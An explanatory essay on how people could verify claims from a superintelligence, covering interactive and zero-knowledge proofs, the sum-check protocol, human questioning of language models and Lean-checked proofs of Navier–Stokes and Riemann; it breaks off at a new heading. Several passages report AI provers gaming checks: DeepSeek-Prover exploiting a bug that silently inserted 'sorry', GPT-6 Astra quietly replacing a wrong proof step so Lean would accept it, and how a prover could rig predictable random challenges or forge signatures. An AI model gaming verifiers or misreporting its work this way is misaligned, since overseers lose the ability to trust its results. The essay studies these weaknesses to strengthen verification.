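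To accept a shorter proof that relies on new axioms, people have to trust those axioms. Most mathematicians trust that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but they might be less comfortable trusting a new axiom that a superintelligence used in a short proof of an important theorem. Adding the theorem itself as an axiom would shorten its proof to one line, so a short proof is no evidence that its axioms are true. There is also no general procedure for checking that a set of axioms is consistent, let alone true.

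These results don't show that anything people care about has only enormous proofs. Gödel built his statement to have only enormous proofs, and Friedman was looking for examples. Most famous theorems have proofs that people can read, but this is weak evidence that other important truths do too, because until recently people could only prove theorems whose proofs were short enough for them to find. Nobody knows how many important open questions have answers too long to read.

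A theorem with an enormous proof isn't necessarily hard to understand, either. Anyone who followed the argument about the googolplex knows why that statement is true, because they accept an assumption that Peano arithmetic lacks. But if we fix everything that people are willing to assume, and a computer could list those assumptions, some theorems would still have only enormous proofs, even from all the assumptions together. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something that people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that definition, such a theorem would have no proof, though it would still be true.

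### What a superintelligence could not know

The same mathematical limits apply to a superintelligence. If it works by computation, it cannot decide for every statement whether a proof exists. It could search much further than people can, but for some theorems, even the shortest proof the axioms allow would be too long for it to write down.

A superintelligence would also face physical limits. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a system with unlimited thinking power, if it had to obey the laws of physics, could not predict chaotic systems for very long, because small uncertainties in them grow exponentially. Their main example is the weather. Simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place.

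Better measurement helps surprisingly little when errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measuring them a million times more precisely would add about twenty days. Precision also has a limit. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can magnify it until it affects events that people can see.

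A superintelligence could still predict a great deal. Heninger and Johnson note that the long-run statistics of a simple chaotic system can be predictable even when its exact path is not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably. If an AI system claimed to know the exact weather in London on a particular day next year, people would have good reason to doubt it, even if they knew nothing about its methods.

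Heninger and Johnson suggest that human behaviour may be partly unpredictable for the same reason. Individual neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, although nobody has established how far this is true of the whole brain. If chaos does affect people's decisions, they argue, a superintelligence would find it harder to control someone precisely over the long term. That protection would be limited, since advertisers and con artists already influence people without predicting exactly what each person will do.

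## How can a weak checker be convinced by a far stronger prover?

People may never be able to read some proofs, but they can sometimes establish that a claim is true by questioning whoever makes it. In a standard example, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but has to guess if they don't.

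If the friend is lying, she has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing right in each round, and about a 1 in a million chance of guessing right in all 20. Greater intelligence wouldn't help her, because nothing she can see depends on the coin if the balls are identical. After 20 correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the balls differ, though he still can't tell which one is red.

### Completeness and soundness

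The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed this kind of questioning into the theory of interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. According to MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026), they changed the traditional idea of a proof by letting the verifier ask the prover questions and choose them at random, while accepting a small chance of error.

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, which must work quickly, that a claim is true. Completeness requires that an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3. Soundness requires that no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false claim with probability above 1/3.

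The verifier can reduce the error rate of 1/3 by repeating the whole process and going with the majority. After 101 repetitions, the chance of accepting a false claim is below one in a thousand. Only completeness depends on the prover's cooperation. A superintelligence could answer badly and fail to convince people of a true claim, so a failed proof doesn't show that the claim is false.

Randomness matters because a prover that could predict every question could write out the whole conversation in advance. The verifier could then check that script as an ordinary written proof, so asking questions would add nothing. Random questions let the verifier check some claims that have no known short written proof.

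A strong prover can convince a weak checker that two networks are different, and not the same network with its points relabelled. If they were the same, a relabelling that turns one into the other would prove it. To show directly that they differ, the checker would have to rule out every relabelling, and a network with 20 points has about 2.4 quintillion of them. Instead, the checker can toss a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which network it came from. If the networks differ, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover has to guess. Nobody knew an efficient way to prove that two networks differ until *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991) presented a proof of this kind.

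### The sum-check protocol

The tests for balls and networks each work for only one kind of claim. The sum-check protocol is much more general. It lets a verifier check the total of a formula's values over a huge number of inputs without adding up those values.

In a small example, the prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = x + 2xy for the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 add up to 4. All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The claim is true, because the four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3.

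1. The prover adds g(X, 0) and g(X, 1), leaving X open, and sends the result, 4X.
2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, in this case 5. Since 4X is 20 when X = 5, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
4. The prover sends g(5, Y), which is 5 + 10Y. The verifier checks that 5 + 15 = 20.
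5. The verifier picks a second random number, 7, for which 5 + 10Y is 75. The verifier then works out g(5, 7) directly, gets 5 + 70 = 75, and accepts.

A prover that falsely claims a total of 5 cannot send the correct formula, 4X, because it would fail the first check. It has to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 1 + 3X. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these two meet only at X = 1, so the lie goes undetected if the verifier happens to pick 1. If the verifier picks 5, the prover is committed to 16 when the right value is 20, so it has to lie again. It could send 5 + 6Y, which passes the next check because 5 + 11 = 16, but agrees with the correct formula, 5 + 10Y, only at Y = 0. If the verifier then picks 7, the prover's formula gives 47 and the verifier's own calculation gives 75, so the verifier rejects the claim.

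A cheating prover has at most a 1 in 97 chance of avoiding detection in each of the two rounds, so the checker accepts a false total with a probability of at most 2/97, or about 2%. In general, the limit is m × d / p, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any variable in the formula, and p is the prime used for the arithmetic. Using a larger prime therefore reduces the chance that cheating succeeds.

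With two variables, the verifier could have added the four values itself. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ values, and a computer adding a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier needs only 100 short rounds and one calculation of g. If no variable in g is raised to a power above 1 and the prime is 128 bits long, the probability that the verifier accepts a false total is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

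That one calculation of g is essential. In an MIT example that works modulo 7, the prover sends a wrong formula that passes every earlier check. The verifier catches it only by calculating the true value at the last random point.

Many claims that don't look like sums can be rewritten as sums. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. Engineers could use this to write a safety rule for a machine with 100 switches as a formula that equals 1 for every dangerous setting and 0 for every safe one. Adding up the formula's values over all settings gives the number of dangerous ones. If the prime is larger than 2¹⁰⁰, a total of zero means that there are none. A verifier could therefore confirm that no dangerous setting exists without trying every setting, even though claims of this kind usually have no short certificate.

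### Claims about games and searches

Computer scientists had generally believed that interactive proofs could verify little more than the problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have short certificates, according to *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992). The paper showed otherwise with a method for checking how many ways N boys can be paired off with N girls if only some pairs are allowed. Calculating this number is extremely hard, but a prover can convince a verifier of it by a process much like the sum-check protocol. Lund and colleagues announced the result on 13 December 1989, according to *IP = PSPACE* (Mittmann, 2006), and the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir extended it thirteen days later.

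*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proved that interactive proofs can verify exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, even if the computation takes longer than the age of the universe.

Lyuu (2006) explains the class in terms of games. A player can force a win if there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every further reply, there is a third, and so on until the player wins. Checking this directly means following every line of play. Shamir turned the statement into arithmetic, roughly by adding values where it has "there is" and multiplying them where it has "for every". Each multiplication can double the powers in the formula, which would soon make it too long to send, so he introduced extra variables to keep the powers low.

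In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A superintelligence could in principle prove to a person with a laptop that one player can force a win from a given position on a large board. The person could be sure of this and still lose when playing as that player, because they would know that a winning strategy exists without knowing the moves.

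Shamir's result also means that no interactive proof with a single prover can verify a problem outside PSPACE, however intelligent the prover is. This is because a computer with enough time and a reasonable amount of memory could go through all possible conversations one by one and work out the best prover's chance of success. Lund and colleagues note that verifiers can go further by questioning several provers who cannot communicate, much as detectives interview suspects separately. That might be hard to arrange with copies of a superintelligence, which could agree on their answers beforehand and might find ways to signal to one another.

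### Being convinced and learning nothing else

The colour-blind man learns from his friend's answers that the balls differ, but nothing more. He already knew each time whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have written out the whole conversation without her. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, called proofs with this property zero-knowledge. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could produce a realistic imitation of the conversation without the prover's help. Most proofs don't meet this definition. For example, someone who proves that two networks are the same by showing how to relabel one of them also reveals the relabelling.

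The man finds the real conversation convincing because he knows he tossed the coin in secret. A recording wouldn't convince anyone else, since he and his friend could have agreed on the answers. If one laboratory questioned a superintelligence this way, everyone else would have to trust the laboratory or question it themselves.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's 1991 paper, which also contains the network test, showed that every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. In one such proof, the prover has coloured a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. The prover randomly swaps the colours, for example by swapping red and blue, and covers every country. The verifier chooses a border, and the prover uncovers the countries on either side. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time.

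The verifier sees only two different colours in a random order, so it learns nothing about how to colour the map. But if no valid colouring exists, there must be at least one border where the two countries have the same colour or one of them lacks a valid colour. On a map with 50 borders, the verifier has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding the fault in each round. The chance of missing it in all of 1,000 rounds is less than 2 in a billion.

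Mathematicians can translate the claim "this theorem has a proof of at most a million lines" into a claim about colouring a kind of map. A superintelligence could therefore convince them that it had such a proof without showing them any of it. They could rely on the theorem if they trusted the axioms, but they would not know why it was true. People can at least study a long proof in Lean after software has checked it, whereas a zero-knowledge conversation gives them no proof to study. Lund and colleagues point out that, under a similar assumption about cryptography, zero-knowledge proofs exist for everything in PSPACE.

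### What the method requires

The verifier in the sum-check protocol ends by calculating g at one point, so someone must first write the claim as a formula. Nobody knows how to do this for the claim that a tax reform will halve poverty. Even some computer calculations are a poor fit, because computers usually round decimals and the original protocol requires exact arithmetic. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, adapts the protocol to check that a total is approximately right. The verifier will probably catch an error that is large compared with the rounding it tolerates, but may miss a smaller one.

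The verifier's choices must also be unpredictable. In the example modulo 97, suppose the prover knows that the verifier will pick X = 5 first. It can claim the false total of 5 and send 76 + 47X. The values at 0 and 1 are 76 and 123, which add up to 199, or 5 modulo 97, as claimed. At X = 5 the formula gives 311, or 20 modulo 97, which is the correct value. From then on, the prover can answer honestly and pass every check. A superintelligence that could predict or tamper with the verifier's random numbers could convince the verifier of any total. Dice would be safer than numbers people make up or a random number generator written by the superintelligence.

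The prover also needs enough computing power to produce the proof. The theory often assumes that the prover's power is unlimited, but a superintelligence would have a limited number of computers. In the basic sum-check protocol with 100 variables, the prover may have to add up roughly 2¹⁰⁰ values. Finding a clever reason why the total is correct might not be enough, because the prover must also supply partial totals that depend on numbers the verifier picks at random. According to MIT, Shamir's method can take the prover exponentially longer than the original calculation.

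Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a more practical method in 2008, in a paper subtitled "interactive proofs for muggles". It works well for calculations that computers can split into many parts and run in parallel. The prover's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the original calculation, while the verifier does little more than read the input. The method would help a person check that a superintelligence had run an enormous calculation correctly, but not whether that was the right calculation to run.

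### Questioning a language model

The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes and that an honest prover always answers properly. Neither assumption holds when a person questions a language model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what guarantees remain when the verifier and an honest prover can both make mistakes.

In the main example, a language model generates a conference schedule, along with a claim that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists each requirement for this to be true, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If one speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser can reject the schedule without checking further.

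Deciding when to accept a claim is harder. Let c be the lowest chance that the organiser carries out a check correctly, and let q be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The organiser starts with a score of 1 and divides it by this number after every pass. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, they accept only once the score reaches 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that this 5% limit holds however the model adapts its answers.

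Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the model might cite the wrong record or the organiser might misread the right one. In each round, the chance that a true claim passes is at least the probability that the model answers adequately times the probability that the organiser checks correctly. The chance that it passes every round is at least that product raised to the power of the number of rounds.

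For a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90% of the time, each pass multiplies the score by only about 1.009, so reaching 20 takes 332 passes. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200 checks and, if the organiser's mistakes were independent, would miss a single conflict just 1% of the time. Random questions are inefficient here because a schedule with one conflict can meet every other requirement. In the sum-check protocol, by contrast, a false total forces the prover to send a formula that is wrong almost everywhere, so one random question usually exposes it.

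Zhang and colleagues also give an example that works better. A person can check the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers, with a quick random test that catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Under reliability figures they assumed for illustration, five such tests would accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly could let through a wrong answer 6.2% of the time, because the longer calculation gives the person more chances to make a mistake. But direct multiplication would also have met their 5% target if it were half as demanding as they assumed.

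The researchers have not tested the method on people. They did run simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 198 difficult science questions. The answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of cases, or 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model.

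On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without revision, but only 25.0% of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood. People questioning a superintelligence could easily do the same. Soundness protects a weak verifier only if the checks have a known chance of exposing a false claim, and in an ordinary conversation that chance is unknown.

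### Checking work that relies on secret data

An AI system may also need to prove something about information it must keep secret. A company might want to show, without revealing the molecule, that its AI-designed drug passes certain laboratory tests. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) asks whether zero-knowledge proofs can always do this when the claim depends on an outside source, such as a laboratory test or a doctor's judgement. The paper calls this source an oracle and assumes that the prover and the checker can both consult it but cannot see how it produces its answers.

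They proved that the answer is no. Their proof uses a table of random zeros and ones with 2ᵐ rows and m columns. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a test, and a zero means the molecule passes that test. The prover claims to know a row of all zeros. The verifier can't look up any entry in that row without first knowing which row it is, just as a laboratory can't test a molecule without having it.

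A dishonest prover could choose any row and behave exactly as an honest prover would if that row were all zeros. The verifier can tell the two apart only by looking at that row, which reveals the secret. The result holds even if the verifier has as much time as the full calculation takes. It also holds for debates between two AI systems, because the opponent and the judge together can act as the verifier.

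Some private checks may still be possible. Chiesa and colleagues showed that no method works for all claims of this kind, but their proof relies on a table of independent random entries, whereas real laboratory results follow patterns. They also found that if the laboratory digitally signs each result, the company can prove that it holds a set of genuine results that support its claim without revealing the results or the molecule. The verifier can check this proof without contacting the laboratory.

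The verifier then has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and keep its signing key safe. The laboratory also still sees the molecule. The proof is sound only against provers that cannot break the cryptography, whereas the sum-check protocol is sound even against an all-powerful prover. It is reasonable to assume that a drug company cannot break the cryptography, but a superintelligence might be able to forge the signatures.

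## What does a computer-checked proof guarantee?

If a superintelligence wrote out a mathematical proof in enough detail, software could check every step without a verifier having to question the superintelligence. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, notes that many of the conjectures AI has recently settled came with formal proofs, mainly in Lean. Once Lean accepts a proof, people can be very confident that a particular formal statement is true. They still have to work out what that statement means and how closely it relates to the accompanying explanation.

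### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which every expression has a type, which describes what kind of thing it is. For example, 7 has the type "natural number". Mathematical statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is an expression, called a term, that has the statement as its type.

The following theorem says that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true:

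```
theorem swap (A B : Prop)
    (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary statements, A and B. The second line assumes a proof of "A and B", called h, and gives the statement to prove, "B and A". The last line is the proof, which takes the proof of B from the right half of h and the proof of A from the left half, and uses And.intro to join them in that order. The resulting term has the type B ∧ A, as the theorem requires, so Lean accepts it. If h.left came before h.right, the term would have the type A ∧ B, and Lean would report an error.

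Harder theorems work the same way. A proof that there is always a larger prime is a function that takes any number n and returns a proof that some prime is larger than n.

People rarely write long terms by hand. They give Lean commands such as "simplify this equation", and a large program called the elaborator turns the commands into a term. The elaborator has bugs, but a much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the term. It works out the term's type by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. Anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't need to know whether a student, a superintelligence or a faulty elaborator produced the term.

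The kernel can also have bugs, so programmers have written independent kernels to cross-check it. A false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in each of them. According to a participant in the online discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), the computer scientist Mario Carneiro found an error in Lean's kernel while developing his own version. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

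Every proof also depends on axioms. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard ones, such as an axiom that lets mathematicians pick a member of any collection that isn't empty. The command "#print axioms" lists the axioms behind a theorem. Independent kernels don't protect against a contradiction in the axioms, since they would all accept the same bad proof. Few mathematicians worry about such a contradiction, and Carneiro showed in 2019 that the rules of an earlier version of Lean are consistent if standard set theory plus some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets is consistent.

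### What people still have to check

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to prove that there are infinitely many odd numbers but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean will accept a correct proof that there are infinitely many primes, and the person may never notice that it is the wrong theorem. Checking the theorem's name doesn't help, because people can give any name to any statement.

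The definitions matter as much as the statement. Where mathematicians leave something undefined, Lean's libraries often supply a default value, such as zero for division by zero. Bastounis and colleagues show how a default value can hide a mistake. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers, and then defines r as 1/(n + 1). There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r is undefined too. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean then accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

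They also prove that no computer program can always tell whether a definition of this kind picks out a number, and conclude that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. This result concerns all possible texts, and people probably face the same limit. It doesn't prevent anyone from faithfully translating an ordinary paper whose author has shown that the objects in it exist.

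Mistranslation is also a practical problem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy looked through the translations and could not find one without a fatal error. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

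People need to read only the final statement in a Lean file and the definitions it depends on. A badly chosen definition that appears only inside a proof can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks how the proof uses it. For a theorem about whole numbers, the reading might take a few minutes. For the claim that a piece of software has no security flaws, people would also have to read a formal description of the software, the computer and everything an attacker could do. If the description left out one kind of attack, the proof wouldn't rule out that attack.

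### Provers that cheat

People also have to consider whether the author tried to fool them. The crudest method is to add the theorem as an axiom, which "#print axioms" would reveal. A subtler one is to start from impossible assumptions. A theorem that begins "let n be a natural number less than 0" can be proved with any conclusion, because there is no such n. The list of axioms would look normal, so a person would have to spot the trick by reading the theorem's statement.

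An author could also attack the software. In 2023 Jannis Limperg, a Lean user, created a proof of a false statement, and "#print axioms" did not flag the proof. Any theorem follows from a false statement, so the same method could have "proved" the Riemann Hypothesis. Lean users now have tools that rerun a finished proof through the kernel without the commands that built it.

AI systems have already exploited a bug of this kind. In April 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some of the proofs in a paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, were invalid. In the version of Lean it used, a command that searched for the next step could fail and silently fill the gap with "sorry", Lean's word for a missing proof. Listing the axioms would have exposed this. The system may not have been trying to deceive anyone, since developers who reward a system whenever Lean accepts its output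 reward it for finding bugs as well as proofs.

Rute started the discussion because he thought the Lean community was unprepared for proofs from cranks and AI systems. He wanted clear guidance on what it takes to show that a Lean file proves an important theorem. He also called for more testing of Comparator, a checking tool which was then at best in beta. It is meant to work as follows:

1. Someone whom the users trust writes a "challenge file" containing the theorem's statement, with "sorry" in place of a proof.
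2. The prover submits a file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator checks that the two statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

This prevents the prover from altering the statement, but the person who writes the challenge file can still get it wrong. It is most useful for famous conjectures, because many experts can examine the statement before anyone submits a proof. In the same discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out that confirming that Lean has verified some lemma in a new paper is much harder. The average referee would struggle to tell whether the lemma in the code matches the one in the paper, and he suggested setting that problem aside for now.

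Chow also argued that people should say which adversary they want to guard against. An AI system that talks smoothly and finds subtle bugs is different from a government with almost unlimited expertise. A superintelligence might have the abilities of both. Elliot Glazer, another participant, suggested translating Lean proofs into Metamath, an older and simpler system. This would leave the superintelligence with less software to attack, though no check can prove that the computer running it is sound.

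### Proofs that nobody could survey

Mathematicians began arguing about proofs by computer long before AI could write them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, using more than 1,000 hours of computer time to work through its many cases. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the whole proof. A traditional proof lets readers see for themselves that the theorem must be true. Tymoczko thought that accepting this one meant relying on something closer to an experiment, with the computer as the instrument, and therefore changing what "proof" means.

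Mathematicians had often relied on long calculations and on other people's theorems without checking them, so the change was less sharp than Tymoczko suggested. But the worry about errors was reasonable, since Appel and Haken had written their programs for this one task. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, finished checking a proof of the four-color theorem in the proof assistant Coq. People then had to trust a general program tested on many other proofs, instead of a special-purpose one, but they still couldn't survey the proof.

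Referees had even more trouble with the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof made up of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years, and its chairman then reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it completely. Hales then started a project to formalise the proof, which he and his collaborators finished more than a decade later, in 2014.

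Formalisation was slow because people had to supply every small step that a written proof leaves out. In 2005 the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook would take about a week. At that rate, one person would have needed more than three years to formalise a 166-page paper. In September 2026, an AI system took 17 hours to formalise a proof of that length.

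### The Navier–Stokes proof

The paper concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, or "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no external force always flows smoothly, while C and D say that the flow can break down under a suitable smooth force.

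On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. The company had given different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that is initially at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that becomes narrower, longer and faster until its speed is infinite, although its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, a different model from the one that found the proof, then took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

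OpenAI published the paper and the Lean files, and said it did not intend to claim the prize. A dispute over credit followed, but the Lean files gave mathematicians good reason to believe the result. Anyone could run the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out.

Even if statement C was translated correctly, it may not have been the right question. Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon posted a proof that OpenAI's blow-up disappears when the force is removed, so OpenAI's method cannot settle the unforced case. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, said that the Clay problem was settled but that "the most important problem is unsolved".

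The Clay Institute had included statement C in its official description in 2000, and OpenAI had explicitly asked some of the agents to work on it, although Howlett writes that the AI had, in a sense, found a loophole. What people wrote down differed from what they most wanted to know, and no proof assistant can check for that difference.

Mathematicians also learned little from the proof at first. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

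### When the code and the paper disagree

On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that Lean had not checked the argument in the written paper. Mathematicians who wanted to understand the result had turned to that paper, and many would have assumed that Lean had checked its argument.

In a simple first example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the true statement that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The AI used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

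The Navier–Stokes files differ from the paper in less obvious ways. Lemma 8.6 in the paper is about a function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and is the rate of change of another function in a particular direction. The lemma uses limits on the size of F's derivatives to limit the derivatives of the other function. To limit derivatives up to order m, the paper uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5.

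The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both arguments split F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. Recovering the other function from F can multiply the size of a wave by roughly |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by roughly |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 derivatives of limited size, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so after both steps they still shrink roughly as fast as 1/|k|³. Their sum over all frequencies is therefore finite, which proves the lemma. The Lean proof instead sums terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative.

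The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more about F to reach the same conclusion. The paper's version looks sound, since totals of this kind are finite for any power above 2. That argument is short and people can follow it, but Lean didn't check it.

The paper and the Lean code also use different estimates to help show that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The paper's estimate depends only on the size of the difference between the solutions, while the one Lean verified also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper relies on a published theorem, which the Lean code avoids by using a different argument.

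This can happen because AI systems translate a written proof by using it as a guide to write a Lean proof, which they revise until Lean accepts it. Lean tests only whether the result proves the theorem. If a step in the written proof is wrong or awkward to formalise, replacing it may be the easiest way to get a proof that Lean accepts. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too.

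The findings of Bastounis and colleagues undermine the argument that OpenAI's paper must be correct because Lean accepted the code. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The mismatched lemmas do not affect that result, because the Lean proof uses its own versions of them. But the paper needs the same review as any other, and other mathematicians should not rely on its lemmas merely because the theorem is true.

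OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, which the researchers noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports the company's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is plausible, and it would mean that software has checked one proof while people have been trying to understand another. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, told the newspaper that he thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem.

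AI could help find such mismatches. GPT-6 Astra identified each of these in just over three minutes, although the researchers had told it where to look and what they suspected. They still had to compare the paper and the code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. This work will grow as proofs get longer, and Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines.

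Experts were still reviewing the written Navier–Stokes proof in mid-October, and had begun to question the basic account of how it works. When the proof was released, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that OpenAI's result relied heavily on a strategy developed by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays reports that several groups of experts now doubt that it did. One critic, the mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora, thinks the resemblance to the earlier strategy may be superficial and that OpenAI may have published the proof before understanding it.

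## What happened when the Riemann Hypothesis was proved in a form nobody could read?

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as both a paper and code, so mathematicians at least had something to read. About ten weeks later, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came only as code. Software confirmed it within about a day, but mathematicians still had to work out why the hypothesis was true.

### What the hypothesis claims

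Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but their exact positions look irregular. Near a large number x, roughly one whole number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of the number of primes below x. For x = 1 trillion, the true count is 37,607,912,018, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263. The Riemann Hypothesis is, in effect, the claim that the estimate's error never grows much faster than the square root of x. At 1 trillion, it implies an error of less than about 1.1 million.

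Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. He extended this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave grows roughly like xʳ, where r is the zero's real part. His hypothesis is that r is always 1/2, which would put all these zeros on one vertical line.

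Mathematicians have checked that the first 10 trillion nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function fit the hypothesis, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's description in the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*. But a single later exception would make the hypothesis false, so only a proof could show that it is true.

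### A release without a paper

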